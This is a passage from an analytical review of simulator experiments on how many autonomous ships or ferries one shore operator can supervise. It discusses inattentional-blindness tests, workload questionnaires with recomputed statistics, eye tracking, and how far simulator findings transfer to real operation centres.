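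Their experiment built on work from the 1970s by the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who showed people a video of a woman with an open umbrella walking through a ball game. Only 6 of 28 people who were following one of the teams reported her, while people who watched without a task always noticed her. Among people who had first practised the task on two similar videos, 48 per cent noticed her. Practice may free some attention for the unexpected, so operators who do the job every day might do better than volunteers after a short training session.

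### Looking without noticing

An eye tracker records where the eyes point, but people can attend to something without looking directly at it. In an experiment that Simons and Chabris describe, the psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock asked people to judge which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer, and then added an unexpected object. When the cross was where people were looking and the object was slightly to one side, about 25 per cent missed the object. When the cross was to one side and the object was exactly where they were looking, about 75 per cent missed it.

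Experienced professionals make the same kind of error. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last set of scans contained a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, though 12 of them had looked directly at it.

This limits what a shore control centre could achieve by tracking its operators' eyes. In the ferry experiment, a warning to operators who had not looked at something important could have helped at most four of the 16 people who missed the gorilla, because the other 12 had already looked at it. Similarly, Arholm's recordings at MARIN showed that participants mostly looked at the sea chart, but did not show what they noticed there.

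The figure of 12 is somewhat uncertain. On a screen 70 centimetres away, an eye tracker that is off by one degree misplaces the gaze by about 1.2 centimetres. If the gorilla was small on the screen, some of the 12 may have been looking at the passenger next to it. The 12 who looked are 75 per cent of those who missed it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 93 per cent. Comparing them with the people who reported the gorilla would also help. If those people looked at it for much longer, many of the others might have missed it because their glances were too brief.

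### Whether the people who said nothing had seen nothing

A person who doesn't report a gorilla may have seen it and forgotten it. Neisser's successors tested this explanation by changing when they asked about the woman with the umbrella. According to Simons and Chabris, 35 per cent of people reported her when the video ran to its end, 33 per cent when it stopped just after she left, and only 7 per cent when it stopped while she was halfway across the court. If forgetting were the main cause, more people should have reported her when they were asked sooner.

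Another possibility is that people notice something faintly but do not feel sure enough to mention it. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) reports newer evidence that people can have some awareness of an object without knowingly seeing it. Researchers can test for this by asking people who deny noticing anything to guess the object's colour or position. If they guess right more often than chance, they must have taken in something.

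For psychologists, this evidence seriously challenges the idea that people are blind to what they don't attend to. It matters less for a shore control centre, because an operator who has a faint impression of smoke on a ferry but does nothing about it helps the passengers no more than one who never saw it. A bigger problem for the ferry experiment is that some participants may have clearly seen the gorilla and taken it for a joke or a fault in the simulator. If they didn't mention it, the count of 16 is too high.

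### How uncertain "half" is

With 16 misses among 32 people, the standard error of the proportion is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 32) = 0.088

The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore extends about 17 percentage points on either side, from 33 to 67 per cent. An exact calculation gives a slightly wider range, from 32 to 68. The true proportion of similar people who would miss the gorilla could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The researchers would have needed about 384 people to narrow the interval to 5 points either way.

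Showing each person several gorillas would not help, because anyone who has noticed one will start to look for more. Each participant can therefore give only one useful answer, yes or no. A takeover time is much more informative because it shows how much slower one person was than another.

Half the viewers of the original gorilla video also missed the gorilla, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. About 79 per cent of Neisser's viewers missed the woman with the umbrella, and 83 per cent of the radiologists missed the gorilla in their scans. The proportion depends on the scene, the task and the object, so 50 per cent is not a reliable estimate for other displays or other kinds of surprise.

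### Probably the same 32 people as in the factorial experiment

The gorilla experiment closely matches the factorial experiment with NTNU's ferries. Both had 32 participants, who were either gamers or navigators, watched for 5 or 30 minutes, and supervised one vessel or three. Veitch and Alsos worked on both. The two experiments very probably took place in the same sessions, although the matching design does not prove that the participants were the same.

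If the two papers used the same participants, they are not independent evidence about ship count. If the 16 people who got three ferries happened to be less attentive than the others, they would tend both to take over later and to miss the gorilla more often. Treating these as two separate findings against three ferries would count one chance difference twice. The papers would still measure different things, namely how quickly people responded to a danger and whether they noticed something unusual.

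The confounding of ship count with traffic would carry over too, so more misses with three ferries could come partly from the heavier traffic.

### One ferry or three

In their abstract, Veitch and Alsos report a "positive correlation to multitasking", where multitasking means supervising three vessels instead of one. This seems to mean that people with three ferries missed the gorilla more often, which would fit Simons and Chabris's finding that people are less likely to notice the unexpected when their task is harder.

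The phrase does not show how much more often they missed it, but the total of 16 misses limits the possibilities. If 16 people had one ferry and 16 had three, the correlation equals the difference between the two groups' miss rates. The table shows what different splits of the misses between the groups would mean, with p values from the chi-squared test, which is an approximation, and Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious in small samples.

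| Missed with one ferry | Missed with three ferries | Correlation | p, chi-squared | p, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0.13 | .48 | .72 |
| 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 0.25 | .16 | .29 |
| 5 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0.38 | .034 | .076 |
| 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 0.50 | .005 | .012 |

If "positive correlation" means statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, at least 11 of the 16 people who missed the gorilla were monitoring three ferries, or at least 12 if the test was Fisher's. A split of 5 and 11 gives a difference of about 38 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 5 to 70. Monitoring three ferries could therefore make people anywhere from slightly more likely to more than twice as likely to miss the gorilla. With three factors tested, there is also about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive if none of them matters.

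Any effect of ship count on noticing the gorilla could come from the display rather than from inattentional blindness. If the gorilla experiment used the same display as the factorial experiment, people with three ferries had to switch the main view between them, so they had less chance to see the gorilla clearly.

Eye tracking showed that at most four of the people who missed the gorilla had failed to look at it. Suppose five of those who missed it were monitoring one ferry and 11 were monitoring three, and that all four who didn't look were in the three-ferry group. Then five people with one ferry and seven with three would have looked at the gorilla and still missed it, which is hardly a difference. The extra ferries would have done harm mainly by keeping people from looking, and a centre could reduce that harm with a better display. If the four were spread evenly between the groups, more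 of the harm would come from divided attention, and a better display would help less.

### Navigators, gamers and the length of the watch

Veitch and Alsos found no clear difference between navigators and gamers in how often they missed the gorilla, or between people who had watched for 5 minutes and those who had watched for 30.

With only 16 people in each group, these null results are weak evidence that the groups perform alike. Even if eight navigators and eight gamers had missed the gorilla, the confidence interval for the difference would run from 35 percentage points in the navigators' favour to 35 in the gamers' favour. The experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference only if the true miss rates were at least as far apart as about 26 per cent and 74 per cent. It could therefore have failed to detect a useful difference made by training at sea.

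Experience could also make operators more likely to miss the passenger. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, gave professional fingerprint analysts and novices a matching task and hid a gorilla in one of the prints. The analysts were more likely than the novices to miss a large gorilla. Robson and Tangen think this is probably because experts have learned to filter out what doesn't matter for the task. A navigator may similarly have learned to watch other vessels and ignore the passengers. If experience both frees attention and narrows it, the two effects could partly cancel out.

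### Whether it matters that operators miss a gorilla

The fingerprint study suggests an objection to counting a missed gorilla as a failure in the ferry experiment. A gorilla on the deck has no bearing on whether the ferry will hit another boat, so an operator who ignores it and watches the traffic may be doing the job well.

Veitch and Alsos argue that supervising autonomous vessels depends specifically on identifying the unexpected, in case the operator has to intervene. Their argument is strong because the automation already handles the situations its designers foresaw. It is even stronger for a passenger ferry without a crew, where the operator may be the only employee who can see that someone has collapsed or climbed over the railing. Like the gorilla, these events are unrelated to steering, but most would be less conspicuous.

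People also miss things that are relevant to their task. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues, who showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked whether it was safe to drive there. Ten per cent did not report a child running towards the road, and over half did not report an adult or a child standing close to it. The participants were looking for hazards, so the objection about irrelevance does not apply. But an operator watching a ferry cross a canal has much longer than 1.5 seconds, so these rates don't transfer to the operator's task either.

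The objection does show that 50 per cent is not an estimate of how often operators would miss a danger. They might be better at noticing a boat on a collision course, which resembles the other boats they are tracking. But tracking one boat can also make it harder to notice another. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality can be less likely to notice others in the same image. The collision scenario in the factorial experiment posed a similar problem, since the ferry stopped for one boat and a second was about to hit it.

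A ferry company would learn more from a test that replaced the gorilla with something an operator should act on. Some of the radiology studies in that review used an unexpected but medically important finding, such as a large breast mass. On the ferry, it could be a passenger falling into the water. The researchers could tell half the participants beforehand that passenger safety was part of their job. If that instruction greatly reduced misses, the gorilla result would mainly reflect what people thought they were supposed to watch.

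If the two NTNU papers do describe the same sessions, the researchers could also compare the takeover times of the 16 people who missed the gorilla with those of the 16 who reported it. Slower takeovers among those who missed it would suggest that noticing the gorilla is relevant to safety. But the order of events would affect the comparison. In Neisser's early work, people who had noticed one odd event were more likely to notice later ones, so seeing a gorilla before the collision scenario might have made some participants more alert.

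## Workload studies in Ålesund and at the Institute for Energy Technology

At NTNU's Ålesund campus, Kari and colleagues recorded the brain signals of three people who monitored three ships and then five, and studied how demanding the work felt to them. All three reported a higher workload with five ships. But almost everything else about the task also became harder, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from the two extra ships.

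### Three ships, then five

The three participants were men who worked in the maritime sector but were not expert simulator users. They sat in the instructor's room of a navigation simulator, which stood in for the shore control centre. Each wore a cap with 32 electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Each man first read a book or newspaper in a quiet room to provide a resting signal, then monitored three container ships in one run and five in another. Each run lasted only 10 to 15 minutes because of limits in the recording equipment.

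During the runs, the operator monitored each ship's speed, heading, engine, rudder and route, and could send it general commands. If a red alarm appeared, he had to inform the ship by radio. This is closer to advising a crew than to controlling an unmanned ship, which would have nobody on the bridge to answer.

After each run, the participants filled in NASA-TLX, the workload questionnaire.

| Participant | Three ships | Five ships | Increase |
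|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.2 | 18.5 | 15.3 |
| Second | 7.5 | 11.86 | 4.36 |
| Third | 5.2 | 16.6 | 11.4 |

Kari and colleagues used the weighted version of the questionnaire. The participant rates the six scales and then goes through 15 cards, each showing two of them. On each card he circles the one that contributed more to his workload. If he rates a scale rᵢ and circles it wᵢ times, the overall score is

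(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

The score is a weighted average of the ratings, with weights that add up to 15, so it can't exceed the highest rating. Kari and colleagues describe a rating scale from 1 to 7, but four of their six scores are above 7. They must have used another scale for these scores or calculated them differently.

How heavy a workload the scores indicate depends on the scale used. The usual paper form of NASA-TLX divides each scale into 20 steps, and a score of 18.5 would then mean that the first participant was close to his limit. Researchers often convert the scores to a scale of 100, on which 18.5 would be a light workload. On either scale, each man rated the second run as more demanding than the first.

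### What else changed with the number of ships

Kari and colleagues designed the two scenarios by combining conditions meant to produce a low workload in one and a high workload in the other. Three maritime pilots approved both scenarios in advance.

| Condition | Three-ship run | Five-ship run |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Kristiansund to Trondheim, low difficulty | Vatlestraumen, a strait near Bergen, moderate difficulty |
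| Other traffic | 5 or more vessels | 15 or more vessels |
| Visibility | Good, in daylight | Bad, at night |
| Weather | Moderate wind, calm sea | Strong wind, choppy sea |
| Radio calls | No | Yes |
| Accident risks | None | Two |

Of the experiments that compared ship counts, the one in Ålesund was the most severely confounded, because six other conditions changed with the number of ships. In NTNU's ferry experiment, traffic increased with the number of ferries. Changing the conditions together in Ålesund still worked well for one of the researchers' purposes, which was to see whether brain signals change when workload rises, because the cause of the extra workload doesn't matter for that test.

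Even one ship would probably have been more work to monitor in the second scenario, because the operator would have had to follow three times as many other vessels, at night and in rough weather, while talking on the radio. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, which combined brain, heart and skin measurements, reports that such environments affected people's cognitive load and performance. It reports finding no effect on physiological stress, which is a reason not to treat workload and stress as the same thing.

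The order of the runs is another problem. Kari and colleagues call the three-ship run the first scenario and the five-ship run the second, and do not mention any participant doing them in the reverse order. Practice may have made the second run easier, or tiredness or an uncomfortable cap may have made it harder.

They could have separated the effect of ship count from that of the surroundings by having each person do four runs, monitoring three ships and then five in both the calm daytime scenario and the night-time one. The average difference in workload between the three-ship and five-ship runs would then give the effect of ship count. They could also have checked whether two extra ships add more work in bad conditions than in good ones, which seems likely, since each ship needs closer attention in a storm.

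In a separate question, the participants rated the stress caused by the number of ships, and their ratings rose. This shows what they blamed for their stress, but it doesn't remove the confounding. A participant monitoring five ships in the dark may sincerely blame the number of ships, even if he would have found the same five easy to monitor in daylight.

### Recomputing the p values

Kari and colleagues tested the questionnaire answers with paired t-tests, which divide the average change per person by its standard error. With three people the test has two degrees of freedom, and the two-sided p value follows directly from t:

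p = 1 − |t| / √(t² + 2)

For the question on overall workload, t is 8.00, so p is 1 − 8/√66, or about 0.015, but Kari and colleagues report 0.15. For radio calls, t is 3.02 and p is about 0.094, but they report 0.94. Both look like decimal errors. The weather results contain a similar error, with t given as 0.11 in the table and 11.00 in the text. Only 11.00 fits the reported p value.

If the participants answered in whole numbers, the averages and t values also determine each participant's change, because only one set of three whole numbers fits each result. These changes all fit on a scale from 1 to 7, so the researchers probably used that scale for these questions.

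| Question | Average increase | t | Printed p | Recomputed p | Individual increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 2.67 | 8.00 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Stress from number of ships | 4.00 | 6.92 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Stress from weather | 3.67 | 11.00 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 3, 4, 4 |
| Stress from radio calls | 2.67 | 3.02 | 0.94 | 0.094 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Stress from accident risk | 1.33 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 0.270 | 0, 1, 3 |

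Kari and colleagues call the increase in workload significant, which contradicts the p value of 0.15 in their table but is consistent with the corrected value of 0.015. The corrected value therefore better supports their claim that the second run was more demanding.

The result still depends on the measure of workload. The same test on the three pairs of NASA-TLX scores gives t = 3.23 and p = 0.084. The average increase is 10.4 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3.4 to 24.1. The interval is wide because the second participant's score rose much less than the other two participants' scores did. Monitoring five ships on a stormy night is almost certainly harder than monitoring three on a calm day, but three participants are too few to show how much harder.

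The result for radio calls is still not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 after the correction, but it should be read differently. All three men reported more stress from the calls, and the average increase was the same as for overall workload, whereas a p value of 0.94 would suggest that the calls made almost no difference. The result missed significance because the men's answers varied more than they did for workload. Kari and colleagues correctly report that the test found no significant effect of radio calls on stress, but a centre should not take this as evidence that operators can handle radio calls without strain.

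The p value of 0.02 for the number of ships should also be treated with some caution. The researchers ran seven tests, including two that compared stress in each run with stress while reading. The usual correction for seven tests lowers the threshold to about 0.007, which none of the results meets. They also did not directly compare overall stress with three ships and with five. Based on the published figures, the p value for that comparison could be from about 0.01 to 0.15, depending on which answers came from the same person.

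### What the brain signals add

The EEG data contain 42,084 samples, far more than the questionnaire data, but they come from the same three men. Thousands of samples from one person can describe his brain activity precisely without showing whether other operators would react the same way.

The researchers calculated the signal strength in five frequency bands for each of the 32 electrodes, then looked for correlations between these 160 measures and the task conditions. The beta and gamma bands, which contain the fastest signals, had the strongest correlations with the number of ships and with the weather.

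These correlations can't separate the effect of ship count from the effect of weather, because the three-ship run took place entirely in calm weather and the five-ship run entirely in rough weather. Any signal that correlates with ship count across these two runs correlates equally strongly with weather. Radio calls and accident risks came at particular moments within a run, so the researchers had a better chance of isolating their effects.

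The individual results give reason to doubt Kari and colleagues' argument that the brain signals and the questionnaires support each other. The first participant had by far the largest increase in NASA-TLX score, but his brain signals correlated only weakly with the conditions. The second had the smallest increase and some of the strongest correlations. No electrode reached a moderate correlation in more than one man.

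Muscle activity may also have contributed. Tension in the jaw and neck produces fast electrical signals that EEG electrodes pick up, especially the electrodes on the sides of the head, where the strongest correlations occurred. Clenching the teeth or talking on the radio could cause a rise in the beta and gamma bands that doesn't come from the brain. The researchers found little or no change during radio calls, which is evidence against talking as the main cause but doesn't rule out general tension.

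The experiment measured how the men felt, not how safely they worked. Kari and colleagues don't report whether the operators noticed the two accident risks or how quickly they responded. They note in their review of earlier research that people generally perform best at an intermediate workload, so a higher workload isn't necessarily worse.

### One ship or three at the Institute for Energy Technology

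The Norwegian project Land-based Operation of Autonomous Ships studied a smaller range of ship counts. According to *Onshore supervision of autonomous ships*, from the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), the maritime technology company Kongsberg Maritime owned the project, and IFE and NTNU were research partners. The project aimed to develop displays and controls for shore control centres.

In *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) used two simulator exercises from this work to study how workload differed between supervising one ship and three, how gamers and navigators experienced it, and how it varied with display design for navigators supervising three ships. They found that workload was higher with three ships than with one.

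The result agrees with MARIN's, where people monitoring three ships also reported a higher average workload than people monitoring one, though that difference was not statistically significant. Two of the paper's four authors worked for the Kongsberg group, which supplies shore control systems. Such a supplier has little commercial reason to want the paper's finding, since its systems are more attractive to shipping companies if one operator can monitor many ships.

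The abstract gives the direction of the difference in workload but not its size. An increase from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale would mean that an operator could still monitor three ships comfortably, while an increase from 60 to 85 would be a cause for concern.

The result may also not be independent of the ferry experiment by NTNU, a partner in the project, which compared the same two ship counts and the same two kinds of participants. If Kaarstad and colleagues used some of the same sessions, their result would have the same confounding with traffic and would add less evidence.

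Kaarstad and colleagues found that display design affected how well navigators understood the situation, and that some designs were particularly difficult for novices. These results help in interpreting the other experiments. In the ferry experiment, Veitch and colleagues found that neither gamers nor navigators excelled, but this may not hold for a desk that requires more knowledge of navigation.

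Earlier studies in the project found that people supervising several ships preferred to see the traffic on a large overhead map. This fits the suspicion that some of the harm from supervising three ferries at NTNU came from the display, because operators had to switch the main view from one ferry to another.

### Eight experienced operators on the Oslo fjord

In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation* (Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues, 2023), the same team tracked where operators looked while supervising three unmanned cargo ships. Seven men and one woman, all trained as navigators, watched a recording of the ships crossing the Oslo fjord between Moss and Horten. Four worked for a ferry company and four for the Norwegian vessel traffic service, and they had 22 years of maritime experience on average.

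All participants watched the same recording, which lasted about 12 minutes. This made the test repeatable, but the participants couldn't steer the ships. Instead, they had to say aloud what they noticed and what they would have done. The display had an overview map on the left, a more detailed map on a large screen in the middle, and video from the three ships on the right.

One of the ships and a leisure boat were on a collision course 523 seconds into the recording. The boat was visible on the map but not on the ship's camera in the hazy weather. The researchers expected participants to want to take control. They conclude from the eye-tracking data that everyone had detected the danger and was focusing on it between 550 and 565 seconds, or about 27 to 42 seconds after the danger began.

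This is one of the few estimates of how long experienced people take to notice a problem on one of three ships. It suggests that the 20-second window used in half of the ferry experiment's sessions could be too short for a surprise on more open water. But only four participants had usable data for this incident, and looking at a boat doesn't prove that a participant understood the danger. When each participant asked for manual control would have been a better measure, but Høstmark and colleagues don't report it.

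For most of the recording, five of the six participants with usable data spent 60 to 90 per cent of their time looking at the maps. By about 600 seconds, however, all four participants included in the analysis of the incident were looking mainly at the video. In interviews, all the participants said they had used the video to confirm what they saw on the map. They were therefore looking for the boat on a screen where, according to the researchers, it was not visible.

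Høstmark and colleagues suggest that this may be attentional tunnelling, the narrowing of attention that Man described in the MUNIN trials. A long look at one ship's video takes attention away from the map and, when the operator is monitoring three ships, also leaves the other two without close supervision. The recording was a good test of this danger because, less than a minute after the leisure boat turned away, another of the three ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots. The paper doesn't report how many participants noticed in time.

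Every participant supervised three ships, so the study can't show whether people with one ship would have noticed the boat sooner. The participants also filled in NASA-TLX, but Høstmark and colleagues don't publish the scores. They mainly wanted to demonstrate a way of analysing eye-tracking data, and they acknowledge that six sets of recordings are too few for firm conclusions about operators.

### Simulator studies from 2025 and 2026

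前畑 (Maehata), 鈴木 (Suzuki) and colleagues (2026) compared how participants in a Japanese ship-handling simulator experiment decided to avoid collisions when monitoring one ship and when monitoring several. Their study, *遠隔操船における複数隻監視の基礎的研究* (a basic study of monitoring several ships in remote ship handling), found that safety depended on both the first decision and whether participants reconsidered it as the traffic changed.

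Takeover time alone doesn't capture this problem. Suppose an operator sees another vessel approaching, turns the ship to starboard in good time and moves on to the next ship. If the other vessel then changes course, the first decision may no longer be safe. An operator with one ship is likely to see the change, but one with several may not return to that ship for some minutes. The abstract doesn't report whether people with several ships reconsidered less often, so this explanation of why monitoring more ships does harm remains a hypothesis.

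Other recent work has put people in charge of several ships without varying the number. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (maritime autonomous surface ships), Murai (2026) presented a test in which an experienced captain monitored four vessels at once. The test was part of the safety work for MEGURI 2040, a Japanese programme for autonomous ships. The captain watched replays of real voyages, with radar, charts, camera pictures and sound, in six scenarios over two days. An eye tracker and a heart sensor recorded his reactions.

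Where the captain looked depended on how congested the water was, while his mental workload remained "stable". The Japanese version of the slides similarly reports no striking pattern in his tension. These results are only somewhat encouraging, because a stable workload can still be high, and a captain watching a replay doesn't have to act on what he sees. Murai concludes that operators need experience of their own ship and of the waters it sails in. That would limit how many ships one operator could monitor in practice, because an operator could not safely take on just any ship in the fleet.

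Murai also lists the ability to combine information that arrives with different delays. For example, if the radar picture is two seconds old and the camera picture is five, another vessel will appear in two places. With four ships, the operator may have to track several such differences at once. A simulator that delivers all its data immediately does not reproduce this work.

In some studies, the scenario includes many more ships than participants actually handle. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five people played a captain responsible for ten ferries, but during the sea trial they overrode the automation of one real vessel. The researchers interviewed them about awareness, workload, trust and the display. The sessions can help designers improve a handover, but they provide no evidence that one person can monitor ten ferries.

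*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* also describes a "six-ships concept" for open sea with little traffic, in which the operator spends about ten minutes on each vessel to inspect all six every hour. Arholm, by contrast, attributed five-minute inspections to MUNIN. Six ten-minute inspections leave no time in the hour for an incident. The review warns that one operator may be unable to handle several ships.

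A Dutch naval trial varied the crew rather than the fleet. MARIN's *Immersive A/B testing* (2026) describes how 12 naval professionals operated a simulated frigate and four uncrewed vessels over two days. In one arrangement, six people worked from four locations, including one who provided technical support from shore. In the other, four people worked from two locations without that support. In both, the crew faced a suspicious vessel and a propulsion fault on one of the uncrewed vessels.

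In the preliminary results, the larger crew had a lower workload, coordinated more smoothly and performed better. MARIN gives no figures, and the arrangements also differed in their locations and workstations, so the benefit of the two extra people is unclear. Unlike the comparisons of ship counts, the trial tested the option of passing one ship's engine fault to a technical specialist so that the operator can keep watching the fleet.

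## How far the simulator results apply to real operation centres

In NTNU's ferry experiment, people monitoring three ferries took control later than people monitoring one. A shipping company could conclude from this that its own operators will also be slower with three ships, or go further and expect them to be slower by the same number of seconds. A simulator has relative validity if it gets the direction of an effect right, and absolute validity if it also gets the size right.

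Suppose operators in a simulator take 30 seconds to respond with one ship and 40 seconds with three. If the same people take 50 and 75 seconds at a working shore control centre, the simulator results had the right direction but showed an added delay of only 10 seconds instead of 25. If they take 50 seconds with one ship and 45 with three, because monitoring a single quiet ship had made them drowsy, even the direction was wrong. A company that knows only the direction can tell whether extra ships slow responses. To choose how many ships to give each operator, it also needs to know the size of the delay, so that it can compare the delay with the time its ships can wait.

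The most direct way to check whether simulator results apply to real operations is to have the same mariners handle the same encounters in a simulator and on the water. The participants at MARIN and NTNU worked only with simulated ships, so how far their results apply depends on how the simulated job differed from the real one and in which direction each difference would shift the results.

### How often two ships would need help at once

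The most obvious difference is how often something goes wrong. Three of the four half-hour runs at MARIN had an incident and each session at NTNU had two, but emergencies on conventional ships are much rarer. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 captains about the times a junior officer had called them to the bridge. Thirty-eight had received emergency calls, on average about 11 in a career.

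Software will probably need help more often than a junior officer does, at least at first. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, argues that a mature autonomous ship must run under automatic control 99 per cent of the time. If an operator needs 20 minutes to deal with each problem, the other 1 per cent amounts to one problem per ship every 33 hours.

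The table shows how often, under different assumptions, a second ship would call while the operator was helping the first. It assumes that the ships sail all year, that each call takes 20 minutes and that calls come at random.

| How often each ship needs help | Double calls per year, three ships | Double calls per year, six ships |
|---|---|---|
| Every 12 hours | 118 | 568 |
| Every 33 hours | 16 | 77 |
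| Every two weeks | 0.16 | 0.77 |

If each of n ships calls λ times an hour and each call lasts τ hours, the number of double calls per hour is roughly

n(n − 1)λ²τ

The rate of double calls depends on the square of the incident rate, because each double call needs two incidents. If calls come every two weeks instead of every 12 hours, they are 28 times rarer, and double calls are almost 800 times rarer. Going from three ships to six makes double calls five times as common, so a company could make that change without more double calls if it cut each ship's call rate by a factor of about 2.2. A safe ship count for one generation of software may therefore be too low or too high for another.

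The assumption that calls come at random matters most when the ships are reliable. With three ships that each call every two weeks, an operator gets 78 calls a year. Suppose one call in 50 has a cause that also affects a second ship, such as a storm, a communication failure or a faulty software update. That gives 1.6 double calls a year, ten times as many as coincidence does. Ships of the same design on the same route are especially exposed to shared causes, and a company would most naturally assign such ships to one operator.

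In MUNIN's test at Chalmers, two ships raised alarms at the same time. The test could at best show how well operators cope with simultaneous alarms, not how often they would face them in a real operation centre.

### Differences that make operators look better than they are

If three ships each need help once every two weeks, their operator waits 112 hours on average between calls, or more than nine 12-hour shifts. In the simulators the wait was rarely more than half an hour, and participants expected trouble. Frequent calls and the expectation of trouble both keep people alert, so the experiments almost certainly overstate how reliably operators would notice a problem in a real operation centre.

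Simulator conditions may also distort the comparison between ship counts. A participant with one ship has an incident as soon as a participant with three, and so largely avoids the boredom of watching a single ship for weeks. At a working centre, an operator with more ships would have more to do and might stay more alert. Infrequent incidents could therefore change the size of the effect of ship count, or even reverse it. The finding that people do worse with three ships is most secure for an operator who is already alert and has to find the right ship quickly, and much less secure for one who has had no incident for a week.

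Expectation can also worsen the performance of people monitoring several ships. Most of Arholm's participants took control early when another ship approached, a habit that hurts performance more with six ships than with one. The results may therefore overstate how hard it would be to monitor many ships for operators who had learned when not to intervene.

Like the frequent incidents, the short sessions make overall performance look better than it would in a real operation centre, because operators tire less in half an hour than in a full shift. It is harder to predict how session length affects the comparison between ship counts. A tired operator might stop checking some ships when monitoring six, but might also stop checking altogether when there is only one.

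Simulated incidents also have clearer beginnings than many real ones. Porathe reconstructs what probably happened on the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power off Norway in March 2019. Between five and nine in the morning, its four diesel generators set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. Nothing more happened until the afternoon, when the ship was in a storm close to land and the generators shut down automatically to prevent damage. The ship, with 1,373 people aboard, drifted to within a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power.

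An operator ashore would have had to see a pattern in 18 alarms that had all cleared, and connect it with the weather ahead, hours before the danger became obvious. That is difficult with one ship and probably harder with three, since each ship adds its own harmless alarms. A 30-minute run with one clear fault can't test this skill, so it probably understates both how often operators would miss slow-developing problems and how much adding ships would matter.

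### Differences that make operators look worse than they are

Participants at MARIN had 20 minutes of practice before their first run. A professional would train for much longer, and would get better at keeping track of which ship is which and knowing when to check each one. Operators with one ship don't need these skills, so the short training probably exaggerates how much adding ships harms performance.

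However, an operator with thousands of hours of monitoring experience could still be out of practice when he has to act. Porathe expects operators of reliable ships to intervene so seldom that they lose their skills and their feeling for how a ship moves. He doubts that such an operator could steer a ship fully by hand, and suggests setting a heading and speed or moving points on the planned route instead. Participants recruited from working crews may have had an advantage over such operators because they had handled ships recently.

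The prototype desks also had faults that a commercial centre should be able to remove. At NTNU, participants monitoring three ferries had to find the right one and bring it into the main view themselves. Kongsberg Maritime describes a desk with a combined view of three ships and a "high attention mode" for a ship that needs help. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that works with the company, explains the idea behind such displays in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. In normal operation, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show a full overview of that ship.

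This design should shorten the search in a handover, so NTNU's results may exaggerate the delay that extra ships would cause in handovers. It doesn't help in a takeover, because the software can't rearrange the screens for a danger it hasn't recognised. Showing only critical information could even make takeovers harder, and increase the effect of ship count on them, if the sign of trouble is a small boat that the software classes as unimportant.

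A simulated collision hurts nobody, which could bias the results either way. People may take less care when nothing is at stake, or may think more clearly without the fear of killing someone. Captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues reported needing 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in their most stressful call, and 3.2 minutes in their most recent emergency. If they remembered correctly, greater stress did not slow them down much. But these figures measure speed, and stress may harm the quality of decisions more.

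Most participants also worked without colleagues. At a working centre, an overloaded operator could ask for help, so the experiments may exaggerate the danger of having one operator monitor many ships. SINTEF reports that if several ships have problems at once, responsibility passes to another crew ashore. That crew needs spare time, which reduces the savings from assigning many ships to each operator. The arrangement also works best when the ships' problems are unrelated, because in a storm that affects the whole fleet, the other crew may have problems of its own.

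Handing over a ship also takes time, because the new crew has to learn what is happening. The operator therefore has to ask for help early enough. In MUNIN's first trials, a captain was available, but the operator in the collision scenario called him late.

### Whether 20 and 60 seconds are realistic

The NTNU ferry experiment gave people either 20 or 60 seconds before a collision. Captains of large ships usually have much longer. Those surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues had about 10.3 minutes available in their most recent emergency and 8.1 minutes in their most stressful one, which is still about eight times the longer window in the experiment.

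The captains also estimated that they need longer, taking 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to decide. Nine of the 47 said five minutes, and the longest estimate was ten. The estimates hardly varied with experience. In five minutes, a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

An operator ashore doesn't have to run up to a bridge, and the survey doesn't separate the time captains took to get there from the time they needed to understand the situation. But a captain who arrives on the bridge can ask the officer what is going on. In the most stressful calls, the captains rated the officer's handover as fully effective in 27 of 37 cases, compared with 18 for the bridge's alarms and messages. They rated the alarms and messages as ineffective in 11 cases and the handover in one. An operator whose ship has nobody aboard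 would have to rely on the alarms and messages, so working out what they meant would take up some of the time saved by not having to reach the bridge.

The estimates come from memory, and people may remember themselves as faster than they were. The sample is also small for a profession with many thousands of members. Still, the figures are useful as an order of magnitude, and they agree with Porathe's expectations for a shore control centre. He thinks an operator already following a situation could step in within seconds, but one busy with another ship would probably need minutes.

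A 20-second window makes little sense for large ships, because even a perfect operator could do almost nothing to prevent a collision that was 20 seconds away. At its service speed of 16 knots, MUNIN's bulk carrier would cover about 0.09 nautical miles in 20 seconds and 0.27 in a minute, while the project's illustration gave a stopping distance of 2.4 nautical miles.

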